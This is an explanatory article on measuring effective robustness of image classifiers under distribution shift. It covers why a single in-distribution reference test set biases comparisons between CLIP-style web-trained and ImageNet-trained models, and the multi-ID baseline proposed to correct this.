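# Measuring effective robustness when models are trained on different data

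## What effective robustness measures

Effective robustness compares image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. It is the accuracy a classifier keeps on unfamiliar kinds of images beyond what its accuracy on familiar ones would predict, in percentage points. The measure is needed because a model that recognises sketches of animals more often than another might handle the change from photographs to sketches better, or might just be more accurate on images of any kind.

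Measuring effective robustness requires two test sets. The in-distribution (ID) test set holds labelled examples from the same distribution as the model's training data, but not used in training. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test set holds labelled examples of the same classes, collected in a different way. The difference between the two is called a distribution shift, and nearly every model is less accurate on the OOD set.

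### Training data and test sets

Most of this research starts from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The commonly used version comes from a 2012 competition and has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, many of them from the photo-sharing site Flickr. An "ImageNet model" here means a model trained only on that dataset.

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from captions instead of class labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes training it on 400 million pairs of images and text from the web. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the model is trained to predict which of 32,768 text snippets was paired with a given image. It can use the same ability to classify images. To separate dogs from cats, you give it the captions "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and take the one it rates as the more likely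 match. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has had no training on labelled examples of the task. With 1,000 captions, one for each ImageNet class, CLIP can classify ImageNet images without having trained on ImageNet's labels.

OpenAI did not release its 400 million pairs, so researchers who want to study the effect of the data usually train their own CLIP models on public collections. The two most relevant here are YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images that OpenAI's researchers filtered from the larger YFCC100M, and LAION, a family of much bigger collections of image-text pairs from the open web. *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* (2023) describes a CLIP model that learned only from the captions in LAION's two-billion-pair collection and classified 80% of ImageNet's test images correctly.

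Four OOD test sets recur in the comparisons:

- ImageNet-V2 is a repeat of ImageNet's own test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered 10,000 new images from Flickr, from about the same years as the originals, and gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions (paintings, toys, embroidery, tattoos and so on) of 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, point out that ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect photographs only, so the test set consists of what ImageNet tried to leave out.
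- ImageNet-Sketch has over 50,000 hand-drawn sketches covering all 1,000 classes, according to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024).
- ObjectNet has photographs of everyday objects against random backgrounds, at odd rotations and from unusual viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

All four are natural shifts, meaning that nobody altered the images to make them harder, whereas synthetic shifts add noise, blur or fake snow to existing pictures. The four natural shifts are still in use. For example, *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports results on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch for a method that adapts CLIP at test time.

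### Why neither accuracy nor the drop is enough

Recht and colleagues ran a wide range of ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2 and found that they lost 11 to 14 points. The surprising part was how orderly the losses were. The ranking of the models barely changed, and a straight line described the relation well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The slope is above 1, so each extra point of accuracy on the original test set brought slightly more than a point on the new one. A higher score on the new test set is therefore not enough to show that a technique makes models more robust. If the technique raises ImageNet accuracy by three points, ImageNet-V2 accuracy should rise by about three points even if robustness hasn't improved.

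The size of the accuracy drop isn't a good measure of robustness either. In the same experiment, a classifier built on Fisher vectors, a method from before deep learning became dominant, lost 11.0 points, falling from 35.1% to 24.1%. The most accurate model lost 10.7 points, falling from 82.9% to 72.2%. The drops are almost equal, even though the models were nearly 48 points apart before the shift. Researchers outside image classification still encounter this problem. *ControlledShifts* (2026), on predicting the paths of moving road users, warns that a weak predictor may lose little accuracy under a shift because it had little to lose, so the paper scores quality and stability separately.

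*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with two models. Model A has 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one. Model B has 90% and 76%. B is one point more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two sets, while A's drops only 5. Taori and colleagues would call A the more robust model. They treat standard accuracy as a confounder because raising it also raises accuracy on the shifted images, and a measure of robustness has to remove that effect.

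### The baseline and the formula

Measuring effective robustness requires knowing what shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, most of which were synthetic and seven of which were natural shifts. For the baseline, they used only the 78 "standard" models, which were trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet training set and used no special robustness techniques. They plotted each model's standard accuracy on the x-axis and shifted accuracy on the y-axis, and fitted a line.

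The axes of that plot are on the logit scale, which rewrites an accuracy p as

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the logit scale, an accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2 and 99% about 4.6. The scale stretches out the region near 100%, where gains are hard to make, so going from 90% to 95% covers more distance than going from 50% to 60%. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so a straight line with a slope other than 1 must eventually leave the range of possible accuracies. Logits have no upper limit, which avoids this problem. The lines also fit better with logits. On ImageNet-V2 the fit had an r² of 1.00 after rounding (1 would mean that standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy perfectly), and on ObjectNet it was 0.95.

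Turning the line back into ordinary accuracy gives the baseline function. In the notation of Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, it is

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

Here x is a model's ID accuracy, w and b are the slope and intercept from the regression, and expit is the inverse of logit. The effective robustness of a model f is then whatever the baseline fails to account for:

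ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

On the plot, effective robustness, ρ, is a model's vertical distance from the line. An ordinary model lies on the line, so its ρ is 0.

Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNet-V2 can serve as a baseline for the example of models A and B. At 80% standard accuracy, the line predicts 68.6% on the shifted images, so model A, with 75%, has an effective robustness of +6.4 points. At 90%, it predicts 79.7%, so model B, with 76%, has an effective robustness of −3.7 points. These numbers are only an illustration, because the line is on the plain scale and 90% lies beyond any model they tested. Model A ranks higher on effective robustness, although model B has higher shifted accuracy.

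Subtracting a baseline also makes ρ less sensitive to how hard the test set is. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that much of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 comes from statistical bias in how its images were selected, and that correcting for this would shrink the drop to 3.6 points. The correction matters a lot for measuring how fragile classifiers are in absolute terms, but less for ρ, because the standard models were evaluated on the same test set, and one that is too hard for all models lowers the baseline too.

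How much one can trust ρ depends on how tight the line is, and older theory gave little reason to expect a line at all. The classical guarantee only bounds the difference between a model's accuracies on two distributions by some distance between the distributions, so points could scatter anywhere within a wide band. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested where the pattern holds, using more than 3,000 trained models. The fit on ImageNet-V2 had an R² of 0.996 across 219 models, and there were similar lines for satellite images and several variants of CIFAR-10, a small ten-class dataset. The pattern failed on other datasets, such as Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from different hospitals. Models with 95% ID accuracy there ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. A baseline fitted to such scattered points predicts very little, and a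 model's distance from it would be mostly noise.

ImageNet-A breaks the pattern in another way. It contains only images that a particular ResNet-50 network misclassified. Models weaker than that network score close to chance on it, while accuracy rises steeply among stronger models, so the plot bends. Later studies of effective robustness often leave this test set out.

### Relative robustness

A high ρ does not make a model useful. A technique could lower a model's accuracy on both test sets and still leave it further above the line than before. Taori and colleagues therefore pair effective robustness with relative robustness. For a model f′ that someone made by applying a technique to a model f, it is

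τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f)

This is the plain gain or loss on the shifted images, and a worthwhile technique should have both ρ and τ above zero.

A model can have positive effective robustness and negative relative robustness. Adversarial training teaches a model on images with tiny alterations meant to fool it. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained models on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which checks whether a model still classifies correctly across nearly identical video frames. The models averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness, but those built on ResNet-50 averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness. On average, the adversarially trained models were more accurate on those frames than their low starting accuracy predicted, but the ResNet-50 versions were less accurate than the ordinary network.

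Measuring relative robustness requires a parent model, which is easy to identify when a technique modifies an existing network. A CLIP model trained from scratch on captions has no parent. One can compare it with an ImageNet model of similar design, but the result depends on which model one picks. Comparisons between models with different training data therefore rely mainly on effective robustness, ρ.

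### What moves a model along the line, and what moves it off

Taori and colleagues found that training on fewer ImageNet images did not change effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, even though smaller training sets contain fewer odd cases. When they cut the number of images by factors of 2 to 32, accuracy fell on both ImageNet's test set and ImageNet-V2, but the models stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies. The same thing happened when they cut the number of classes to 500, 250 and 125 and tested on the 125 classes that all the models had been trained on.

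Miller and colleagues repeated the exercise on CIFAR-10 with random subsets from 1% to 80% of the training data. They also varied model size, regularisation and optimiser settings, and tested networks after every pass through the data. Each time the points stayed on the line, with an R² of 0.99. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers and kernel machines, which have little in common with deep networks, fell on the same line.

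The subsampling result lets people read the line as a property of the training distribution, because a random subset has the same mix of subjects, lighting and camera angles as the full set and differs only in size. If dataset size, architecture and training time all move a model along the line, they can't explain why some model sits above it. The main remaining candidate is the kind of images the model learned from. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) use this reasoning in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* to rule out the size of CLIP's training set, 400 million images, as the reason for its robustness. They argue that the size improves CLIP's accuracy but doesn't change its effective robustness.

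This is an empirical regularity with exceptions. Taori and colleagues note that their subsets were all smaller than ImageNet, so the pattern could change once a dataset is large enough that ID accuracy is nearly saturated. Some techniques raise a model above the line without new data. Combining two image-distorting methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R but none on ImageNet-V2. New data also does not always raise a model above the line. Among models trained on much more data than ImageNet, Taori and colleagues found effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 of 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, 1.5 for networks trained on a billion Instagram images, and −0.23 for a network trained on 300 million images from Google's internal JFT collection.

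### The CLIP result

Those gains were small for such enormous amounts of data, and CLIP's were much larger. According to Fang and colleagues, most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while the original CLIP models lost about 6. The best-known CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNet-V2. In Recht and colleagues' experiment, DenseNet-161, an ImageNet model with slightly higher standard accuracy (77.1%), scored 65.3% on ImageNet-V2. Their linear fit predicts 64.4% on ImageNet-V2 for a model with CLIP's standard accuracy, so CLIP is nearly 6 points above the prediction.

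OpenAI's announcement said that CLIP shrank the "robustness gap", the difference between benchmark accuracy and accuracy on shifted images, by up to 75%. Later work using the same measure has found the same thing. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) places OpenAI's zero-shot models well above the baseline on an average of five natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) finds positive effective robustness on natural shifts for every CLIP model it tested. It also finds that relative robustness, measured against corresponding ImageNet models, improved on every natural shift except ImageNet-V2.

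OpenAI's explanation was that ImageNet models are like students who study only past exam papers, so their scores overstate their ability. CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet, so its ImageNet accuracy was a fairer measure of its ability. To test this explanation, OpenAI fitted a simple ImageNet classifier on top of CLIP's features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven datasets of shifted images did not improve.

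This can support OpenAI's story, but it should also make one a little uneasy about the measure. The extra training moved CLIP to the right on the plot without moving it up, so its effective robustness fell. On average, CLIP was no worse at classifying shifted images than before, but its ImageNet score had risen, and the baseline uses that score to predict accuracy on shifted images.

The formula calls the ImageNet score acc_ID, for in-distribution (ID) accuracy. The name is accurate for a model trained on ImageNet, since the test set comes from the same distribution as the training images. Zero-shot CLIP learned from captioned web images, so ImageNet is to some degree a shifted test set for it too. If CLIP's ImageNet score understates its accuracy on images like its own training data, β predicts too low an accuracy under shift and ρ comes out too high. Shi and colleagues found that the conclusion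 can reverse with a different reference test set. They explain that a single ID test set reflects ID performance for all the models only if all of them trained on the same dataset and the test set matches it.

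## Why a single reference test set favours models trained on other data

The reversal appeared when Shi and colleagues compared 36 ImageNet models with 13 YFCC models, using ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test set. For the ID test set, they could use either ImageNet's own test set or a YFCC test set, which they made by setting aside captioned YFCC images and labelling them automatically with ImageNet class names. Each of these is in-distribution for only one group of models.

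They plotted ImageNet-V2 accuracy against accuracy on each candidate reference test set, using the logit scale and only the classes that appear in all the test sets. They then fitted one line to the ImageNet models and another to the YFCC models. With ImageNet accuracy on the x-axis, the YFCC models' line was higher except at very low accuracies. With YFCC accuracy on the x-axis, the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher. The models and their ImageNet-V2 accuracies were the same in both plots, so which group appeared more robust depended only on the choice of reference test set.

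The ImageNet group included CLIP models as well as ordinary classifiers, so the comparison was not simply between those two kinds of model. Shi and colleagues trained these CLIP models on ImageNet photographs with the caption "A photo of a [class name]".

The first of the two plots agrees with earlier work by Fang and colleagues, who reported that YFCC models consistently have higher effective robustness than ImageNet models, with ImageNet accuracy as the only reference. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes from its training images and not from learning with language. Part of their argument still holds despite the reversal. They trained a CLIP model and an ordinary classifier on the same set of about 464,000 ImageNet images, one with the original Flickr captions and the other with class labels, and the two kinds of model followed roughly the same line. Both learned from the same images,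 so changing the reference test set shouldn't favour either. Their step from "YFCC models sit higher on this plot" to "YFCC models are more robust" is weaker.

### The same reversal on CIFAR-10.2

CIFAR-10.2 is a newer test set built to resemble CIFAR-10's. An ImageNet model can classify CIFAR-10.2 images without further training, because CIFAR-10's ten classes correspond to groups of ImageNet classes. You enlarge the images and restrict the model's predictions to those ImageNet classes.

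Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that ImageNet models used in this way sit above the line for CIFAR-10 models, as they had expected. A model trained on CIFAR-10 learns some patterns that help more on CIFAR-10's own test set than on CIFAR-10.2, and an ImageNet model could not have learned them. The ImageNet models still lost some accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, which suggests that its images are also a little harder.

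When Shi and colleagues controlled for CIFAR-10 accuracy, the ImageNet models had higher CIFAR-10.2 accuracy than the CIFAR-10 models, but when they controlled for ImageNet accuracy, the ImageNet models had lower CIFAR-10.2 accuracy.

In both experiments, ImageNet models look less robust when ImageNet is the reference and more robust when the reference is the other group's test set. A bias against whichever group trained on the reference data would produce this reversal, whereas it's hard to see how a fixed property of the models could.

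### The bias as an omitted variable

Omitted-variable bias arises when a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome and is correlated with a variable it includes. The regression then wrongly attributes the omitted variable's effect to the included one. Here, the outcome is OOD accuracy, the omitted variable is accuracy on the second test set, and the included variable is the training data.

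A small model makes this precise. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a fit to anyone's results. Let test set A match the training data of one group and test set B match that of the other. Write u for the logit of a model's accuracy on A, v for the logit of its accuracy on B, and z for the logit of its OOD accuracy. Suppose that neither group has any robustness advantage, so that one equation holds for every model:

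z = a·u + b·v + c

Suppose also that accuracy on B rises with accuracy on A:

v = p·u + q

The slope p is the same for all models, but q is larger for those trained on B, so B-trained models do better on B than A-trained models with the same accuracy on A. We write Δq for the difference in q between the two groups.

Now suppose a researcher has only test set A. Putting the second equation into the first gives

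z = (a + b·p)·u + b·q + c

This describes two parallel lines, one for each group, and the B-trained models' line is higher by b·Δq. If the researcher has only test set B, then u = (v − q)/p, and

z = (a/p + b)·v − a·q/p + c

The lines are parallel again, but now the B-trained models' line is lower by a·Δq/p. If a, b and p are positive, the reversal follows from the home advantage alone.

In this worked example, a = b = 0.5, c = −0.5 and p = 1, with q = −0.4 for A-trained models and q = +0.4 for B-trained models.

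| Comparison | Model | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on A | A-trained | 70.0% | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| Equal on A | B-trained | 70.0% | 77.7% | 63.4% |
| Equal on B | A-trained | 77.7% | 70.0% | 63.4% |
| Equal on B | B-trained | 61.0% | 70.0% | 53.7% |

In the first comparison, the B-trained model looks 9.7 points more robust, entirely because it is better on B, which the researcher hasn't measured. In the second, the A-trained model looks more robust by the same 9.7 points. The same equation for z describes both models, so neither gap reflects a difference in robustness.

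In this example, the gap is constant on the logit scale but not in percentage points. If both models scored 95% on A, it would shrink to about 3 points. In real data, the gap isn't exactly constant even on the logit scale. Shi and colleagues' two lines cross at very low ImageNet accuracies, so their slopes must differ somewhat.

### When the bias would vanish

If b were 0, A would be a fair reference for both groups, because accuracy on B would add nothing to a prediction that already uses accuracy on A. B would still be an unfair reference if a were above 0. When ImageNet is the reference, however, the YFCC models have higher effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 than the ImageNet models. If b were 0, that gap would have to be a real difference in robustness.

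The bias would also vanish if q were the same for both groups, meaning that training on B gave no special advantage on B. Fairly direct evidence contradicts this for ImageNet and web data. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, searched LAION's captions for ImageNet's classes and built a test set, LAIONet, of 822,000 images in 915 of the classes. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet, while zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on the two test sets differed by only about 2 points.

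As a rough check on the 0.8 in the worked example, suppose an ImageNet model's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, a drop of 0.54 on the logit scale. For a CLIP model near 75%, a change of 2 points is about 0.1 on the same scale. With p = 1, Δq would be between 0.4 and 0.65, depending on whether CLIP's accuracy rises or falls, so 0.8 is on the high side but not unreasonable.

Shirali and Hardt attribute the difference to how the images were chosen. ImageNet's annotators looked at each candidate image before accepting it, which favoured stereotypical examples of a class. LAIONet's selection used only the text, so the images within a class vary more. CLIP's own text encoder helped to choose the LAIONet images, which may have given CLIP an edge, but Shirali and Hardt repeated the selection with a different text encoder, MPNet, and their observations were consistent.

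The gap in q may be much smaller between two web collections, which would matter when comparing YFCC models with LAION models, for example. At first sight, though, such collections look very different. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), neural networks identified which dataset an image came from with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, when the options were YFCC, ImageNet and CC, another web collection of captioned images.

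But Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that such networks mostly detect traces of image resolution, which remain after resizing. When they grouped images from the major web collections by content, the groups matched the source datasets at close to chance level. If the content is that similar, a model trained on one collection should have little advantage on that collection's test images over a model trained on another. This is an inference, because they measured the similarity of images, not the accuracy of classifiers trained on them. The clustering result also concerns web collections, so it doesn't weaken the LAIONet evidence about ImageNet.

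Language models show a related pattern. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) studied how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another, where loss is the model's prediction error on text. The pretraining data determined the trend, while model size and even large differences in architecture had limited effect. Two models can therefore be equally good on one dataset and differ on a second because they learned from different data, which is what unequal q would look like for language models.

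### When a real gain would look the same

The derivation assumed that neither group was more robust. If B-trained models really are more robust, their z gains an extra term r, and with A as the reference their line is higher by b·Δq + r. A single plot shows only this sum, so a reader can't separate the bias, b·Δq, from the real gain, r.

The reversal doesn't prove that r is 0 either. With B as the reference, the B-trained models' line is higher by r − a·Δq/p, so it is lower whenever r is less than a·Δq/p, which is 0.4 in the worked example. If r is 0.2, a real gain of about 5 points, the B-trained model looks 14.2 points better among models that score 70% on A. Among models that score 70% on B, it looks 4.8 points worse, even though it is more robust by construction.

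Looking at both plots together doesn't solve this. The same points would appear if r were 0 and the equation were z = 0.25u + 0.75v − 0.4. The B-trained models would then have no robustness advantage, and accuracy on B would matter more for OOD accuracy than accuracy on A would. Choosing between the two accounts therefore requires an assumption or further evidence.

The ImageNet-R results are consistent with both readings. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the YFCC models look more robust on ImageNet-R's renditions when ImageNet is the reference. When YFCC is the reference, the two groups have similar accuracy, so the advantage disappears but does not reverse. YFCC accuracy may be nearly sufficient to predict ImageNet-R accuracy for both groups (a close to 0), or a real gain for the YFCC models may happen to offset the bias against them.

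A real gain is plausible in principle. Miller and colleagues describe a simplified setting in which the shift moves the data partly in a random direction. Classifiers that learn only from the original data can't anticipate this direction, so they all fall near one line. Extra training data may contain information about the direction, and a model that uses it can rise above the line. For example, a web collection with many drawings could provide such information for a test set of sketches.

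One way to look for such a gain is to continue training, or fine-tune, every model on ImageNet, so that ImageNet becomes in-distribution for all of them. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) reports on 55 models trained first on other data and then on ImageNet. None had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, although one had a billion parameters and had trained on two billion image-text pairs. On ImageNet-Sketch, some kept a substantial advantage. *Interpreting CLIP* likewise finds that the effective robustness of CLIP models, averaged over five shifts, falls after fine-tuning on ImageNet but remains significant.

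This suggests that much of the apparent gain on ImageNet-V2 came from the choice of reference, and that the gain on sketches came partly from something else. I would not rely on this evidence too heavily, because fine-tuning changes more than the model's ImageNet score and may remove some real robustness. A fine-tuned model has also still learned from the other data, so it may be better on B than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. In that case, its remaining advantage could still be bias.

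### Why neither test set is the right one

We could say which of the two plots to believe if all the models had trained on the same distribution, but an ImageNet model and a YFCC model have no training distribution in common. Using either test set as the only reference therefore means measuring one model in distribution and the other out of distribution.

A neutral third test set, out-of-distribution for both models, wouldn't necessarily remove the bias, because one model's training data might still resemble it more closely than the other's. The bias could be smaller or larger than before, and the plot wouldn't show its size.

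ImageNet can still be a sensible reference if you know only two models' ImageNet scores and training sources and want to predict which will do better on ImageNet-V2. The first plot shows that it will usually be the YFCC model. This prediction is sound whether the difference comes from robustness or from unmeasured accuracy on other photographs, but treating the gap as a measure of robustness alone is misleading.

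Researchers have continued to treat ImageNet as in-distribution for every model since the 2023 demonstration. For example, *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses ImageNet as the "in-distribution" benchmark for CLIP. The label does little harm when researchers compare ways of adapting one CLIP model, because all the versions share the same pretraining data, but it matters much more when the models were trained on different data.

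The OOD label depends on the training data too. *LAION-C* (2025) argues that existing OOD test sets are often no longer OOD for models trained on web-scale data, because that data probably includes the blur, noise and other corruptions those test sets use. It offers a new test set with six artificial types of distortion. When an ImageNet model is compared with a LAION model, both axes of the usual plot can therefore have a different meaning for each model.

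## Measuring against several in-distribution test sets

Shi and colleagues propose using both reference test sets at once. They prepare one ID test set for each training distribution in the comparison and predict a model's OOD accuracy from its accuracies on all of them. The amount by which the model's actual OOD accuracy exceeds this prediction is its multi-ID effective robustness. The older measure, which uses one reference test set, is single-ID effective robustness.

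With two training distributions, the baseline function is

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets, w_x and w_y are slopes, and b is the intercept. On the logit scale, this is a flat plane above two axes, where the older baseline was a line above one. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_1(f), acc_2(f))

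where acc_1 and acc_2 are its accuracies on the two ID test sets. If w_y were 0, the plane would give the same predictions as a single-ID line.

The equation z = 0.5u + 0.5v − 0.5 from the worked example is a plane of this kind. Suppose a B-trained model scores 70% on A, 77.7% on B and 65% on the OOD test set. The line for A-trained models predicts 53.7%, so the model's single-ID effective robustness is about +11 points. The plane predicts 63.4%, so its effective robustness against both test sets is about +2 points. The other 9 or 10 points came from the model's advantage on B.

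The term "in-distribution" is looser here than before, because each ID test set matches the training data of only some of the models. Shi and colleagues assume that the ID test sets are at least closer to one another than to the OOD test set. For example, photographs from ImageNet, YFCC and LAION resemble each other more than they resemble sketches. Shi and colleagues did not study how the measure behaves when the training distributions are very different.

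### The procedure

To compare ImageNet models with YFCC or LAION models, Shi and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained models on each dataset alone, using either all of it or a random 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%. Smaller subsets produce weaker models, which spreads the points over a wide range of accuracies. They discarded models with less than 5% accuracy on ImageNet.
2. They trained more models on mixtures of the two datasets, in several proportions.
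3. They kept only the classes that appear in all the test sets involved. A comparison on ObjectNet can therefore use at most the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet, for the ID accuracies too. (YFCC and LAION have captions instead of class labels, so their ID test sets get labels by matching captions to class names.)
4. They converted every accuracy to a logit and fitted the plane by ordinary least squares. This method picks the w_x, w_y and b that make the sum of the squared prediction errors as small as possible. Each OOD test set gets its own plane.
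5. They turned the plane's predictions back into accuracies and subtracted them from the models' actual OOD accuracies.
6. They checked the fit with R² and the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the prediction error in percentage points.

The fit minimises errors in logits, but ρ is in percentage points. An error of 0.1 on the logit scale is about 2.5 points for a model near 50% OOD accuracy and about 0.9 points for one near 90%. Two models can therefore be equally far from the plane in logits and have different values of ρ.

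Shi and colleagues take a high R² as a sign that the models have similar effective robustness. I think mean absolute error is a safer measure, because R² depends on how widely the accuracies are spread, and a pool that includes models trained on 5% of a dataset has a very wide spread. In the YFCC comparison on ImageNet-V2, the single-ID baseline made the YFCC models look more robust than the ImageNet models, yet its R² was 0.990. Its mean absolute error was 1.44 points, compared with 0.54 for the plane.

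Adding a second predictor can never lower R² on the models used in the fit, so some improvement is automatic. But with 103 models in the comparison, a useless predictor would remove only about 1% of the leftover variance on average, far too little to explain the fall from 1.44 to 0.54.

### Why the fit needs mixtures

Training on a smaller random subset moves a model along its group's line, so subsets alone can't show how much each ID accuracy matters. Within one group, the two accuracies rise and fall together. In the worked example, an A-trained model's logit on B is always 0.4 below its logit on A. All three planes in this table fit the A-trained models perfectly, but they disagree about the B-trained model with 65% OOD accuracy:

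| w_x | w_y | b | Predicted OOD accuracy, A-trained model at 70% on A | Predicted OOD accuracy, B-trained model at 70% on A | ρ of the B-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.7 | 53.7% | 53.7% | +11.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 53.7% | 63.4% | +1.6 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.3 | 53.7% | 72.1% | −7.1 |

This is why a multi-ID baseline can't rely only on ImageNet models, the way Taori and colleagues' baseline did. The same B-trained model would look very robust, ordinary or fragile depending on which of the equally good planes the researcher got.

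Adding the B-trained models to the fit determines which plane to use. But the two groups form parallel lines, and any two parallel lines lie in a common plane, so the fit would be perfect even if the B-trained models had a real robustness advantage.

Training on mixtures produces models between the two lines, where the plane can be wrong. Suppose the B-trained models have the real gain of 0.2 on the logit scale from the previous section's example. The unmixed models then lie exactly on the plane z = 0.25u + 0.75v − 0.4. For a model trained on a mixture, with 70% accuracy on both A and B, the plane predicts 61.0% OOD accuracy. If the mixture gives the model the whole gain, it will score 63.4%, and the error will show that the baseline is missing something. If the model gets only half the gain, it will score 61.0%, exactly as predicted. Mixtures can therefore reveal a real gain, unless the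 gain grows linearly with the advantage on B.

Shi and colleagues made each mixture by taking a share λ of one dataset and 1 − λ of the other. For ImageNet with YFCC or LAION, they used λ = 0.01, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. Because these are shares of each dataset and not of the mixture, mixing ImageNet and YFCC at λ = 0.5 gives roughly 0.64 million ImageNet images and 7.5 million from YFCC. Of the 103 models in the YFCC comparison, 54 were trained on mixtures, as were 56 of the 107 in the LAION comparison.

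They also tested what happens without this step. They fitted the plane once with the mixture models and once without, and each time measured its mean absolute error on the mixture models, in percentage points:

| OOD test set | YFCC mixtures, left out of the fit | YFCC mixtures, in the fit | LAION mixtures, left out of the fit | LAION mixtures, in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
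| ImageNet-R | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.56 | 1.19 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.98 | 0.94 | 2.62 | 2.03 |
| ObjectNet | 1.73 | 0.95 | 2.91 | 1.47 |

Some of the difference is expected, since errors should be smaller for models that were used to fit the plane. The columns for left-out models are more informative because they test the plane's predictions on models it wasn't fitted to. A plane fitted only to unmixed models was off by less than 3 points on average on every test set, and by less than 1 point on ImageNet-V2. Leaving out the mixtures made a big difference only on ObjectNet, where errors were nearly twice as large.

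### What it means to pool all the models

Taori and colleagues fitted their baseline to standard models and measured other models against it. Shi and colleagues fitted theirs to the ImageNet models, the web-trained models and the mixtures together, so that it does not favour models trained on any one source.

Pooling changes what ρ means, because least squares with an intercept makes the errors average exactly zero over the fitted models on the logit scale. In percentage points the average can differ slightly from zero (it is about 0.1 across the YFCC comparison). An overall average near zero therefore follows from the fit and can't show whether the pool as a whole is robust or fragile. The evidence has to come from differences between the groups, the size of the errors, and models left out of the fit.

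Suppose 36 ImageNet models and 13 YFCC models have the same range of accuracies on both ID test sets, but the YFCC models are better under the shift by 0.2 on the logit scale. A baseline fitted to only the ImageNet models would give them an effective robustness of 0 and the YFCC models +0.2. A baseline fitted to both groups would give about −0.05 and +0.15, even though the ImageNet models haven't become worse. The difference between the groups is still 0.2. In practice, the groups also differ in their ID accuracies, so the fitted plane can tilt to fit both groups better, which may shrink the difference.

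Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, gives an example of how much the choice of pool can matter, although with only one ID test set. The experiment compared two ways of using a pretrained "teacher" network. One was to fine-tune a copy of it, and the other was to train a new network to imitate its attention maps, which show where in an image the network gathers information. Ponnock compared three pairs of models, using the probit scale, a close relative of the logit scale:

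| Gap in effective robustness (fine-tuned minus imitating) | Imitating models left out of the fit | All 24 models in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | −0.084 | −0.018 |
| Pair 2 | −0.046 | −0.012 |
| Pair 3 | +0.042 | +0.053 |

Pooling removed about three quarters of the gap in the first two pairs but slightly widened it in the third. Ponnock warns that the 24 models, with ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%, are not enough to estimate this kind of baseline precisely.

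Models left out of the fit avoid this problem because they don't affect where the plane lies. Shi and colleagues tested several downloaded models, including OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M. They had trained their own LAION models on a random 15 million of the same image-text pairs, so the LAION test set still matched the OpenCLIP models' training distribution. For the OpenCLIP models, the mean absolute error over the four OOD test sets was 2.6 points with the plane and 22.6 points with the single-ID line.

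### When the models share a training set

Multi-ID effective robustness is meant for models with different training data. If all the models were trained on one dataset, that dataset's test set is a fair reference, and adding a second one can change their ranking. Shi and colleagues measured the agreement between single-ID and multi-ID rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Among models trained on ImageNet in the LAION comparison, τ was 0.97 on ObjectNet but only 0.31 on ImageNet-V2. Among models trained on LAION, with LAION as the single reference, τ was −0.49 on ImageNet-V2.

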